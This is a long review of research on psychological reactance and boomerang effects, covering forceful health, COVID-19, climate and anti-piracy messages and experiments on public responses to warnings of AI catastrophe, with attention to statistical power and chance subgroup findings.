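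*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 health studies with 10,658 participants and examined the links from forceful language to felt threat, from felt threat to reactance, and from reactance to persuasion. Petrova (2026) reports in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* that forceful wording made people feel their choices were being restricted, and that this feeling was strongly associated with reactance. The link from reactance to persuasion was consistent but relatively weak.

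Ma and colleagues also listed the features that make a message forceful, including commands such as "must" and "have to", absolute claims, exclamation marks, and statements that the reader has no choice. The number of these features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to how people will react to any particular message.

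Li and Shi (2025), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, combined 33 studies and reported an estimate for each link they examined. They linked wording directly to reactance, without including felt threat as a separate step.

| Link | Through anger | Through negative thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Forceful rather than mild wording → reaction | .21 | .17 |
| Reaction → persuasion | −.23 | −.18 |
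| Product of the two | −.048 | −.031 |

Correlations this small are hard to picture, but for two groups of equal size they convert into standard deviations:

difference in standard deviations = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

The forceful wording raises anger by about 0.43 standard deviations, and this anger lowers persuasion by about 0.10 standard deviations. That is about 2.4 points on the 0 to 100 scale of concern about AI used in the earlier hypothetical experiment, which has a standard deviation of 25. Adding the effect through negative thoughts brings the loss to about 4 points, but this counts some of the loss twice because anger and negative thoughts are closely linked. A reasonable estimate is therefore between 2 and 4 points. Researchers would need about 1,600 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between a mild and a forceful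 message, and many reactance experiments have fewer than 300 people in total.

*When Visual Communication Backfires* provides a check that includes felt threat. In its experiment with environmental appeals, each additional standard deviation of felt threat went with 0.38 to 0.49 standard deviations more reactance, depending on the images people saw. Each additional standard deviation of reactance went with an effectiveness rating 0.21 to 0.52 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two lowest figures and the two highest gives a drop in rated effectiveness of 0.08 to 0.25 standard deviations for each standard deviation of felt threat.

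### What the multiplication assumes

The calculation assumes each link is causal, but the researchers randomly assigned only the wording, then measured anger and attitudes in the same people. Someone who already distrusted vaccines would probably be angrier at the CDC's post and also rate vaccines lower, whichever post they saw. The true loss from reactance would then be smaller than 0.24 points.

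It also assumes that the links are equally strong for everyone. *When Visual Communication Backfires* reports that in the environmental experiments, political conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every message. If the people who feel most threatened are also those whose opinions suffer most, multiplying two averages will understate the loss. The table also combines figures from different sets of studies, which assumes that those studies are comparable.

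The most important assumption is that forceful language affects opinion only through reactance. A command might also show that the speaker thinks the matter is urgent, or make clearer what the reader should do. Bernard's study of 396 people (*Examining the Use of Alternative Restoration Scripts on the Psychological Reactance Process*) found that forceful messages about exercise and nutrition felt threatening and provoked reactance, yet produced more positive attitudes than mild ones did. The product in the table therefore estimates only the harm done through reactance, and a forceful message could do enough good in other ways to outweigh it.

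### Orders during the pandemic

Krpan and Dolan's COVID-19 research is the best test of that possibility because it includes a group that received no message. On 23 March 2020, British prime minister Boris Johnson announced a lockdown, saying "You must stay at home!" Krpan and Dolan wanted to know whether orders like this made people less likely to comply.

The researchers measured behaviour in their first study and found almost nothing. They ran two more studies with a fuller set of measures. The last one, in September and October 2020, included 1,969 people in Britain. Everyone saw six recommendations, such as washing hands often and staying two metres from others, and chose the one they could improve on most. The control group received nothing further. A second group read a message asking if they would be willing to do their best and telling them they were not obliged to. The third group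 read that they "absolutely must" follow the recommendation over the next two days and comply under every circumstance. Three days later, the researchers asked everyone what they had done.

| Average score | No message | Request | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt threat to autonomy (1–7) | 2.85 | 2.91 | 4.51 |
| Anger at the message (1–7) | 2.45 | 2.34 | 3.51 |
| Negative thoughts (1–7) | 2.88 | 2.64 | 3.49 |
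| Intention to comply (0–10) | 5.16 | 6.38 | 5.74 |
| Reported behaviour (0–4) | 1.87 | 2.04 | 1.83 |

The command clearly provoked reactance, and people who received it intended to comply less than people who received the request. But they still intended to comply more than people who received no message. The request raised intentions by 1.2 points and the command by 0.6, so the command was about half as effective. A researcher who compared only the command and the request might conclude that the command had backfired. An earlier study with 1,719 people also found that commands produced stronger intentions than no message, both for COVID-19 advice and for general health advice on matters such as sleep and exercise.

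Krpan and Dolan explain this as two opposing effects. They estimate that being told to do something raised people's intentions by about 1.5 points, while the feeling of lost autonomy lowered them by 0.5 and anger at the message lowered them by 0.4, leaving a gain of 0.6. These estimates depend on the same assumption about causes as the chains above, but the averages in the table come directly from random assignment.

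None of the wordings reliably changed behaviour. The small advantage of the request in the last row was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and it disappeared when the researchers pooled their studies. People often fail to act on their intentions, particularly when doing so takes self-control.

In the comparison of request and command, the request group had to say whether they intended to comply, while the command group only confirmed that they had read the text. Stating an intention may strengthen it, so some of the request's advantage may not come from politeness. The messages also came from researchers, and a real order from a government that could issue fines might have felt quite different.

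The command made people angry at the message but not significantly more hostile to the study it came from, which suggests that annoyance doesn't automatically lead to source derogation. In the earlier study, people who thought their choices had serious consequences for society reacted somewhat less to the command. It raised felt threat by about 1.9 points among people at the top of the scale for such consequences, compared with about 2.8 among those at the bottom. Orders about AI would presumably most annoy people who doubt that it is dangerous, who are also the people the speaker most needs to persuade.

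Most earlier research on forceful language did not include a group that received no message. Li and Shi's figures, for example, compare high levels of forceful language with low levels. They support the advice to prefer mild wording, but they can't show that a forceful warning is worse than no warning.

### Climate appeals

Climate campaigns resemble AI warnings more closely than exercise advice does, because both concern a danger to everyone and often ask for new laws. Researchers at LMU Munich ran two online experiments, one with more than 500 Instagram users and one with more than 1,100. Participants saw posts about climate change from a German public broadcaster. Posts that gave facts and also pressed readers to take personal responsibility, for instance by flying less, caused more reactance than posts that gave only facts.

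The researchers say that bare facts also provoked some reactance, which readers expressed differently. Under the posts with added pressure, people often complained about limits on their freedom. Under the factual posts, they questioned the quality of the science, cited references and proposed other measures. LMU Munich interprets this as frustration disguised as rational argument. That may be true of some comments, but readers who felt no pressure and weren't convinced would write much the same ones.

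Factual messages can persuade people on average even if they annoy some. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) combined 20 experiments, with 19,200 participants, that compared a message about the scientific consensus on climate change with a control condition. Recent studies had suggested that such messages cause reactance among conservatives, but the overall effect on attitudes was small and positive. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement was similar in form, since it told the public what many experts believed and gave no instructions. However, AI researchers agree much less about extinction than climate scientists do about warming.

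Resistance also depends on who is asked to act. Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks (2023), in *Is it Up to Me or Them?*, gave 623 people an article on reducing transport emissions, attributed to a climate scientist. The article asked either for individuals to change their habits or for changes in policy, in more or less controlling language. People who read the appeal to individuals felt a greater threat to their freedom, produced more counterarguments and supported the recommendations less. More controlling language also increased the felt threat to freedom.

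The blogger Stephen Heins, in *How to Convince those Dumb Deniers Part Eleventy Fifty-Seven*, reposted long passages of the paper to mock it. He summarized it as finding that people resist more when asked to make sacrifices than when told that things must be done, "especially by others". His objection is fair, because people may prefer policy appeals if they expect others to make the sacrifices, and that alone could explain why they supported the individual appeals less. It doesn't explain as easily why they also felt a greater threat to their freedom, though a person who resents a demanding request may well agree with hostile statements about it.

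In a later experiment, reported in *The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication*, the same team (Bilfinger and colleagues) varied both how threatening the article made climate change sound and whom it asked to act. The more threatening version made people more afraid. Appeals to individuals again made people feel their freedom was more threatened and increased reactance, but making climate change sound more dangerous did not significantly change the difference between individual and policy appeals on any measure. So a campaigner who describes a terrible danger and asks governments to act could frighten people without making them feel they have lost a choice.

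Bilfinger and colleagues (2026) compared scientists and activists and found that appeals to individuals damaged trust in both. Taking a public stand may be safer than telling people how to live. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) tested the common fear that activism damages scientists' credibility and found, as their title says, that *A little bit of activism increases trust in climate scientists*. That finding may not apply to stronger statements, such as accusing an industry of gambling with everyone's lives.

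Policy appeals also have limits, because a policy can restrict people as much as advice can. In a study of climate mandates in Nature Sustainability, Germans objected more to car bans than to limits on short flights, according to Newswav's *Forcing lifestyle changes could weaken support for climate action*. The researchers suggested that trains gave travellers a realistic alternative to flying. One of them, Dr Schmelz, said that people are more open to policies they think are effective, and to policies that don't seem to restrict their freedom. Mother Jones (2026), reporting on the same research, describes the political consequences of climate mandates as potentially dramatic and cites a 2023 German law, which effectively banned new gas heating systems but allowed exemptions and offered subsidies.

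### What lowers resistance

Mild wording has the best evidence for reducing resistance. In the COVID-19 study, the polite request scored 2.91 for felt threat, almost the same as the 2.85 for no message, and avoided about 96 percent of the increase that the command caused. In the vaccine experiment, "please choose" did less well, averaging 3.09 on a similar seven-point scale. Its participants had not completed their vaccinations, and some probably felt pressured by any CDC post on the subject.

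The COVID-19 request also told people that they were not obliged to comply. *The Utility of Choice-Enhancing Language in Emergency Preparedness Messages* tested this kind of wording more directly. Researchers showed 174 people a message about preparing an emergency kit that included either "the choice is yours" or "you must". The "you must" message produced more felt threat and then more reactance, which was associated with worse attitudes and weaker intentions to prepare a kit.

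Some campaigners instead keep the command and add a closing line telling readers the choice is theirs. According to *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, such postscripts reduce reactance mainly when the message is forceful. They may even do harm when it is mild, as Bessarabova found in a study of recycling appeals (*The Dynamics of Reactance and Cognitive Structure*), possibly because readers who felt no pressure start to wonder why the speaker is reassuring them. Adding "but of course it's up to you" to a calm statement about AI could therefore backfire.

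Timing also matters. *When reactance effects persist despite restoration of freedom* describes an experiment in which researchers threatened people's freedom to choose an option, which changed how attractive the option seemed, and then restored that freedom. The change disappeared if they restored it immediately, but only shrank if they waited. The researchers noted that people may have experienced a threat and its immediate withdrawal as a single, unthreatening event. For campaigners, this suggests acknowledging people's freedom to choose in the same message, since a clarification a week later would probably help less.

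Speakers can also warn people in advance that a message may make them feel pressured, a technique called inoculation. Unlike a postscript, this works mainly when the message is mild. It carries a risk, since forewarned people are harder to persuade.

Humour increased reactance in the vaccine experiment. The joke was that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child need not worry about what is in a vaccine. People who found it funny showed less reactance, which lowered reactance scores by 0.17, but the joke also raised them by 0.33 for reasons unrelated to how funny people found it, for a net increase of 0.16. It did not make the command feel less threatening. The researchers suspect that it made the CDC look flippant during a deadly pandemic. A joke about human extinction would run a similar risk, particularly if listeners already doubt that the speaker is serious.

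Petrova reports that Ma and colleagues suggest stories and positive framing as ways to convey urgency without provoking resistance. Stories may help, since a reader can follow one without being told what to do, but the suggestion was not among the results of the meta-analysis. The case for positive framing is weaker. Climate Matters also advises campaigners to emphasise what people stand to gain, but when Li and Shi combined the studies that compared messages about gains with messages about losses, the correlation with reactance was −.02, which is practically zero. Hong Kong Baptist University's *Ditch the directives* fairly concludes that tone matters more than framing. Replacing "we could all die" with "we could all survive" would therefore do little to help an AI campaigner avoid reactance.

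Climate Matters lists other ways to support a reader's autonomy, based on recommendations by Léo Toussard and Thierry Meyer. These include giving a good reason for the request, admitting that it will be difficult and offering more than one way to help. Mike Farjam of the University of Hamburg suggests presenting climate change itself as the threat to freedom. People worried about AI can similarly argue that a few companies are risking everyone's lives without asking. That would direct listeners' resentment at the companies, though listeners may also ask what the speaker wants in return.

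Mild language has drawbacks too, since it can sound unimportant or dull. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) examines this trade-off in feedback from chatbots. But a speaker can avoid commands without the hedging that Nate Soares objects to.

It is also unclear how long the benefit of careful wording lasts. Bessarabova's results suggest that reactance may fade over time, in which case a campaigner loses little by annoying people once. Petrova raises the possibility that repeated bossy messages could build up a general resistance to advice. Both could be true if people get over a single irritating message but not a constant stream of them.

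### Which freedom does an AI warning threaten?

Most of this evidence comes from messages that tell people to change their own behaviour. Ma and colleagues included only studies of personal health and left out studies of actions that mainly benefit others, such as organ donation. AI catastrophe warnings are even less like personal health messages, because they usually make a factual claim and call for a policy.

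Laboratory messages can also be harsher than real ones. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* quotes an organ donation message from an earlier experiment that began "Stop the denial!" and told readers what "a reasonable person" would do. Real campaigns are unlikely to use such wording, so experiments like this one may exaggerate how much reactance ordinary messages cause.

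Three sentences show how differently AI messages can bear on a listener's freedom.

"AI could kill everyone" contains no request, so it doesn't threaten the listener's freedom to act. It might still threaten their freedom to remain undecided, since Fransen and colleagues note that a message that seems to impose an opinion can also provoke reactance. But the word "could" leaves room for doubt. "AI will kill everyone" leaves much less, and Ma and colleagues would probably class it as an absolute claim. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is just as absolute, though it also contains no order.

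The closest evidence on plain statements of danger comes from the messages about climate consensus, which were slightly persuasive on average. People who reject "AI could kill everyone" are therefore more likely to do so because they doubt the claim or distrust the speaker than because they feel their freedom is threatened. A speaker who wants to reduce the pressure can say how confident they are and why. Telling the listener "the choice is yours" would make little sense, because nobody can choose whether AI is dangerous.

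**"You must stop using it"** is the closest of the three to the laboratory messages. It is a command, and it threatens a specific freedom, the use of chatbots and other AI tools. It also targets something many people do repeatedly, and it usually appears in a text-only message. By Chou's account of Li and Shi's results, forceful language provokes the most reactance under these conditions. In Brehm's theory, the threat also depends on how important the freedom is to the listener, so the command threatens someone who writes reports with a chatbot every day much more than someone who has never wanted to use one.

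A command to give up AI might still achieve more than saying nothing, as the COVID-19 commands did. But the participants in that study had chosen a recommendation they thought they could follow better, and most British people accepted that the virus was dangerous. A chatbot user may not believe that AI is dangerous or that giving it up would help. One person's boycott would do almost nothing to prevent extinction, so the command would be hard to justify even to someone who shared the fear. Few prominent warnings of AI catastrophe include it.

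**"Governments must halt it"** also uses the word "must", but it addresses governments and leaves the listener free to disagree. Bilfinger and colleagues' results suggest that such appeals feel less threatening than demands for personal change. What the listener would lose depends on what "it" means. A halt to training more powerful models would leave today's chatbots in place and take away products that nobody has used yet. A ban on existing systems would resemble the car bans that Germans disliked, because it would remove something people rely on.

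An AI engineer or start-up founder has much more at stake than other listeners and may hear the same sentence as a threat to their livelihood. Others may feel reactance on their behalf. Schmelz's point about effectiveness also applies. A listener who thinks China would keep developing AI anyway, as Senator Cruz argued about regulation, would see a national halt as a restriction with no benefit. Unlike softer wording, a proposal for an international agreement addresses that concern.

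Age differences provide a rough test of whether reactance explains why extinction messages do badly. Young people tend to show more reactance than older people, and *Persuasion and Psychological Reactance* describes controlling commands as especially likely to alienate them. If people disliked extinction messages because they felt pushed, the young should have liked them least. In the Seismic Foundation's message test, however, 18- to 24-year-olds ranked existential risk higher than most other groups. Age groups also differ in many other ways, including how much they know about AI, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

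In studies where the speaker gives readers direct orders about their own lives, forceful wording lowers scores by perhaps 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with mild wording. The drop from reactance should be smaller for warnings that give no orders. Campaigners would still lose almost nothing by dropping the word "must", but if a large part of the public rejects their warnings, wording is unlikely to be the main reason.

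## How often does a warning produce the opposite opinion?

A forceful warning can be less persuasive than a mild one without causing a boomerang effect. In a 1944 book about how Americans choose a president, Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues reported some boomerang effects among people who resented what they had read or heard. Researchers have since looked for such reversals in large samples and seldom found them. The best-known examples come from smaller studies, none of which measured reactance.

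### Three reported reversals

An often-cited argument against alarming messages comes from climate research. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed that people want to believe the world is just, orderly and stable. News of a coming catastrophe threatens that belief, and people can protect it by denying the catastrophe.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes a first experiment in which 97 Berkeley undergraduates filled in a scale of belief in a just world. The students then read one of two news articles, which opened identically but went on to describe either dire consequences or possible solutions. The second experiment had 45 participants. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, half of them unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always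 prevail", and half unscrambled sentences saying that it often won't. Among people with a strong belief in a just world, dire messages increased scepticism about climate change when they offered no solution and reduced it when they did.

In this mechanism, the message threatens a person's worldview rather than their freedom, so it is not reactance. A campaigner who accepts this explanation should describe a solution, such as a treaty, but needn't soften the tone.

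The evidence is thin, though. The experiments had 142 participents in total, and they compared two articles or two sets of sentences rather than a warned group and an unwarned one. With 45 people split into two groups, a difference must reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. That is 15 points on the 0 to 100 scale of concern used earlier, far more than most short messages achieve. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), Feinberg, Willer and two colleagues called the original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people. That paper was a plan and gave no results.

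Hart and Nisbet (2012), in *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication*, included an untreated group. They recruited 240 adults at shopping malls in rural upstate New York. A third read nothing, and the rest read a news story saying that climate change could spread diseases such as West Nile virus among people who work outdoors. The story named and pictured eight farmers at risk, who lived either nearby or far away in Georgia or France. Hart and Nisbet predicted that Republicans who read about distant farmers would support climate policy less than Republicans who read nothing.

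On average, neither story changed support. But the distant story's effect depended on party, as the researchers had predicted. Their published coefficients imply that it lowered support by roughly 1.7 points, on a scale from 3 to 21, among people midway between "lean Republican" and "Republican". It raised support by about as much among people equally far to the Democratic side. With only about 80 people per group, 1.7 points is close to the smallest fall the study could have detected.

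Hart and Nisbet did not measure anger or whether readers felt threatened. They proposed that Republicans identified less with distant victims, and found that this was true of the farmers in their stories. This explains why the story about distant farmers did worse than the one about local farmers, but not why reading about a farmer in France would be worse than reading nothing, since the untreated group had no victims to identify with. No one seems to have directly replicated the study.

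The third case involved actual threats. In *Psychological Reactance to Anti-Piracy Messages explained by Gender and Attitudes*, Whitman, Murad and Cox (2024) asked 962 British adults how often they illegally watched films or television in a typical week. Participants then read one of three messages from real campaigns, or nothing, and said how often they would do it in future. The message from Crimestoppers, a charity, warned of computer viruses. A "graduated response" notice, like those universities send to students caught pirating, threatened to block the reader's computer from the network and mentioned legal action. The third message, from a friendlier campaign called Get it Right, asked people to support creative work.

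Men who read the virus warning intended to pirate 31 percent more than they had before, and men who read the legal threat 18 percent more. Women intended to pirate 23 percent less after the virus warning and 52 percent less after the legal threat. These percentages compare people's intentions with their own past behaviour, so they don't show the effect of reading a message compared with reading none. The table shows that effect, using the published regression. It gives the change in intended acts of piracy per week relative to the untreated group, with standard errors in brackets (those for men are calculated from the published ones).

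| Message | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Virus warning | +2.5 (1.2) | −1.9 (0.9) |
| Legal threat | +1.2 (0.7) | −2.3 (0.8) |
| Friendly appeal | +1.2 (0.8) | −0.2 (0.8) |

Only the virus warning raised men's intentions to pirate by more than two standard errors, and the margin was small. The friendly appeal contained no threat, yet it raised them as much as the legal threat did. If the legal threat provoked reactance, something else must have caused the same rise in the friendly group, unless both rises were noise. The study had 353 men, fewer than 90 per group on average, and the largest increases came from the smaller number who approved of piracy.

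Whitman and colleagues inferred reactance from the increase in piracy intentions, as researchers did before Dillard and Shen devised a measure of it. They also suggested that men who approved of piracy looked for flaws in the message, and that the virus warning's statistics gave them more to dispute. That would explain why the virus warning did worse than the more direct legal threat. Whitman told the science site PsyPost that future research could examine whether threatening messages provoke anger, and that two follow-up studies were coming (*Psychological reactance*, Dolan, 2024). Whitman and Cox's later paper, *The rising tide of piracy*, examines social risks and norms and does not repeat this experiment.

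### Searches for backlash in large samples

The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made reversals famous in 2010. They gave people mock news articles, some of which corrected a false claim. Conservatives who read that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did. Nyhan and Reifler named this the "backfire effect", and many people concluded that fact-checking was futile.

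Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on other topics. They showed participants misleading statements by politicians of both parties, sometimes followed by a correction from a neutral government source. According to Poynter (2016), their early results covered 8,100 people and 36 topics, and only the Iraq correction backfired. That reversal disappeared with simpler wording. By the time they published in full, they had tested 52 topics on more than 10,000 people and found no reliable reversal. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85 percent of issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives.

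According to Flynn and Li's *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter's explanation for why backfire is rare is that arguing against a correction takes mental effort, which most people avoid. The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026) lists more than a dozen later studies that found no backfire and notes that Nyhan and Reifler, who proposed the idea, worked on several of them.

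Corrections concern facts, and people may defend their opinions harder. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, therefore tested opinions on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They defined backlash for a single person as:

effect of a message = opinion after the message − opinion without it

A person has backlashed if a message arguing for a policy makes them support it less than they would have without the message. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message, so researchers randomly assign people to groups and compare the groups' average opinions. Guess and Coppock looked separately at people who had supported each policy beforehand and people who had opposed it, because most theories predict backlash among those whose views the message contradicts.

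The gun control experiment was a hard test because it began about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016. In a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans, evidence against gun control made supporters about 7 percentage points less likely to favour stricter laws. Evidence for gun control barely changed opponents' views, but it did not make them more opposed.

In the minimum wage experiment, 1,169 people watched two videos (an *Errata* note corrects the published number by one). Some watched videos about dull points of wage law and serve as a reasonable substitute for an untreated group. Compared with them, opponents of a higher minimum wage who saw two videos in favour raised their preferred wage by about $1.20 an hour, and supporters who saw two videos against it lowered theirs by about the same amount.

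Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 main estimates were in the direction of the message. The exception was smaller than its standard error. Everyone in the death penalty experiment read two research reports, so it is less useful for judging whether giving people evidence is worse than giving them none.

Guess and Coppock acknowledge that these averages could hide a few people who moved the other way. They also used fairly calm material, and speculate that evidence could push people's opinions further apart where opposing sides routinely insult each other. This sometimes happens in arguments about AI on X.

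Some studies have found reversals. Jack Zhou's 2016 experiments found boomerang effects among Republicans who read climate messages. In a 2014 study, Nyhan and colleagues found that correcting a vaccine myth made people already averse to vaccination less willing to vaccinate, and Nyhan and Reifler reported a similar result for flu vaccine in 2015. The vaccine finding is the best candidate for a repeatable reversal, though Nyhan worked on both vaccine studies.

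### Newer tests of climate messages

The largest recent test in this field is *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). It compared the ten most-cited climate messaging strategies in a single experiment with the same measures, using 13,544 Americans. The journal accepted the plan before the researchers knew the results, which made it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Feinberg and P. S. Hart were among the co-authors.

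Six of the ten messages shifted several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. Their effects varied little between parties, contrary to theories that a message will persuade one party and repel the other. None of the messages increased donations to environmental causes. Voelkel and colleagues had also run five smaller replication studies of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 people, and found only limited evidence that the strategies persuaded anyone.

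Another experiment tested 11 messages on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. A message meant to arouse negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information the most. But no message made people do more of a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several made them do less. Members of the team, writing for Resilience, argue that people who think everyone is doomed may see no point in making an effort. Such people would do less out of hopelessness, but they could still believe the warning. Some participants may also have been tired, since those who received a message had more to get through before the task.

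Alarming messages can also simply fail to persuade. *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults* (Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues) repeated an experiment in which a threatening climate appeal had raised young adults' sense of risk and their willingness to become activists, but found neither effect.

### Why the results differ

One reason is that the studies tested different kinds of message. A correction about Iraq only gives readers information, whereas a notice threatening legal action is meant to control what they do. So finding that corrections rarely backfire doesn't prove that threats rarely do. But "AI could kill everyone" is more like unwelcome information than a threat to punish the listener, so the large studies are the better guide. The meta-analyses of forceful language mostly lack an untreated group, but in the COVID-19 experiment that had one, even commands raised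 people's intentions to comply.

The type of message can't be the whole explanation, though. Hart and Nisbet reported a reversal even though the news story they used was calm and contained no demands.

How often a warning backfires also depends on what a study measures. Wood and Porter measured what people believed, while the piracy and vaccine studies measured what they intended to do. Someone can accept a fact and still resent its implications, or find another reason to carry on as before. A listener might come to think AI is more dangerous but become less willing to support the group that warned them. Researchers who measure only concern about AI would miss the drop in support, and those who measure only support could mistake the drop for a change of mind about AI.

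Some reversals are reasonable updates. Hart and Nisbet cite a study in which an energy-saving campaign increased consumption among households that were already very efficient, some of which relaxed after learning how their use compared with their neighbours'. Similarly, if someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 50 percent hears that Anthropic's head of alignment science puts it at a little over 10 percent, their estimate may fall because they trust him.

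Small studies also produce more dramatic findings, because they can detect a tiny effect only when chance exaggerates it. Journals and reporters then pay more attention to these surprising results than to the many experiments that found nothing unusual. Guess and Coppock suggest that this imbalance may help explain why so many people believe backlash is common. Still, an experiment that finds no reversal can't show that reversals never happen.

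### Chance reversals in subgroups

Researchers usually report reversals in part of an audience, such as Republicans or men who approve of piracy, while the average opinion barely changes. Some of these reversals may be real, but the more subgroups researchers test, the more likely they are to find one by chance.

Under the usual 5 percent standard, a test of a message with no effect has a 2.5 percent chance of giving a significant result in the harmful direction. It therefore has a 97.5 percent chance of not doing so. If researchers check ten independent subgroups, the chance of at least one false reversal is:

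1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22, or about 22 percent

If each test has a 2.5 percent chance of a false reversal, the chance of at least one across 20 independent subgroups is about 40 percent. The exact figure will differ in practice because subgroups overlap, since a person can be young, male and conservative. Researchers can reduce the overall chance of a false reversal by requiring stronger evidence from each test. With ten subgroups, cutting the allowed chance in each from 2.5 to 0.25 percent lowers the overall chance to about 2.5 percent.

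The same problem arises when a study tests many messages and outcomes. A third-party online summary of *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* lists two reversals in the full sample. One message lowered concern about climate change by 0.76 points, and the message that increased belief the most lowered donations by about 4 points. Ten messages and five outcomes make 50 tests, so even if no message had any effect, chance would produce about one harmful result (50 × 0.025 = 1.25). The drop in donations is large enough to deserve another test, but not yet enough to build a theory on. A downward shift in one subgroup after an AI warning calls for the same caution.

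Predicting in advance which group will react against a message gives much better protection against chance findings. Hart and Nisbet predicted this reaction among Republicans, and Whitman and colleagues predicted it among men and people who approved of piracy, so the 22 percent figure doesn't apply to their main results. But neither study was large, and a predicted result can still be a fluke.

### What would be convincing

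To show that an AI catastrophe warning causes a boomerang effect through reactance, researchers would need four things.

To measure how often a warning produces the opposite opinion, researchers would need a group that receives no warning. Ideally, this group would read an unrelated text of the same length, so that boredom affects everyone equally. Other groups would read the same facts about AI, some in mild language and some in forceful language.

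Before collecting any data, the researchers would also have to say whose opinions they expect to move against the warning. Obvious choices are people high in trait reactance and, if the message tells people to stop using chatbots, those who use them every day. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a four-point fall on the 0 to 100 scale, the study would need about 610 of these people in each group. If they make up a fifth of the public, researchers would have to recruit about 3,000 people per group or screen for them first.

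The researchers would have to measure felt threat to freedom, anger and counterarguing, along with trust in the speaker, hopelessness and belief in a just world. If reactance is the cause, the forceful version should produce more reactance and a larger fall in concern than the mild version. If concern falls equally after both versions, that would suggest the cause is the content of the warning or the speaker.

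Finally, another team should repeat the experiment with new participants and the same prediction. A search of ten subgroups has about a 22 percent chance of finding a false reversal, but the same subgroup has only a 2.5 percent chance of reversing again by luck. The chance of both happening is roughly 1 in 180.

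## What experiments with AI warnings found

In experiments, warnings about AI catastrophe raised concern about AI slightly on average. Some of these experiments included a control group that read no warning, but none seems to have met the standard of proof for a boomerang effect caused by reactance. Hardly any of the researchers asked participants whether they felt pressured by the warnings.

### Headlines about catastrophe

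The largest tests examined the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments during 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

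Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, gave one group five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how much each would matter if it happened.

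The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
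| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing catastrophe, whereas an average boomerang effect would have made the first two rows negative. Converted to a 0-to-100 scale, the increases are 6 or 7 points for the five-point scale and about 3 points for the ten-point scale.

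The only sign of distraction came from the second study, where people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less (−0.42). A deepfake may look minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the result narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not recur in the larger third study.

Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge a flaw in the capability question. People rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so a higher rating could mean that they were more worried or just that they thought the technology was more powerful. Lee Vinsel's complaint about criti-hype was that warnings make people believe in the technology's power. A rise in these ratings fits both his account and the campaigners'.

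In the third study, participants rated catastrophe as less likely than immediate harms, regardless of what they had read. This helps explain how the extinction message could rank last in Trippenbach and colleagues' test without alienating anyone.

These headlines were sober and contained no commands. The results are good evidence that the subject itself doesn't put off the average reader, but they provide little evidence about how people react to an angry thread by someone they distrust.

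### A frightening article and a hopeful one

A master's student at the University of Oxford randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles that warned about AI in different emotional tones. Every article explained that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe because someone misused it or it escaped human control. The fearful article described only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. Participants then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

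The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. In the control group, 2 percent gave the risk of extinction the highest rating, compared with 9 percent of those who read the fearful article. If the groups were equal in size, about 6 people gave that rating in the first group and 27 in the second, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The low end of the scale matters more for the question of backlash. Readers of the fearful article were about a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest rating. If a minority of them had responded by deciding that AI is harmless, they should have chosen it more often than the control group did. A few readers may still have moved from 4 to 3, but the article did not create a noticeable group of people who dismissed the risk.

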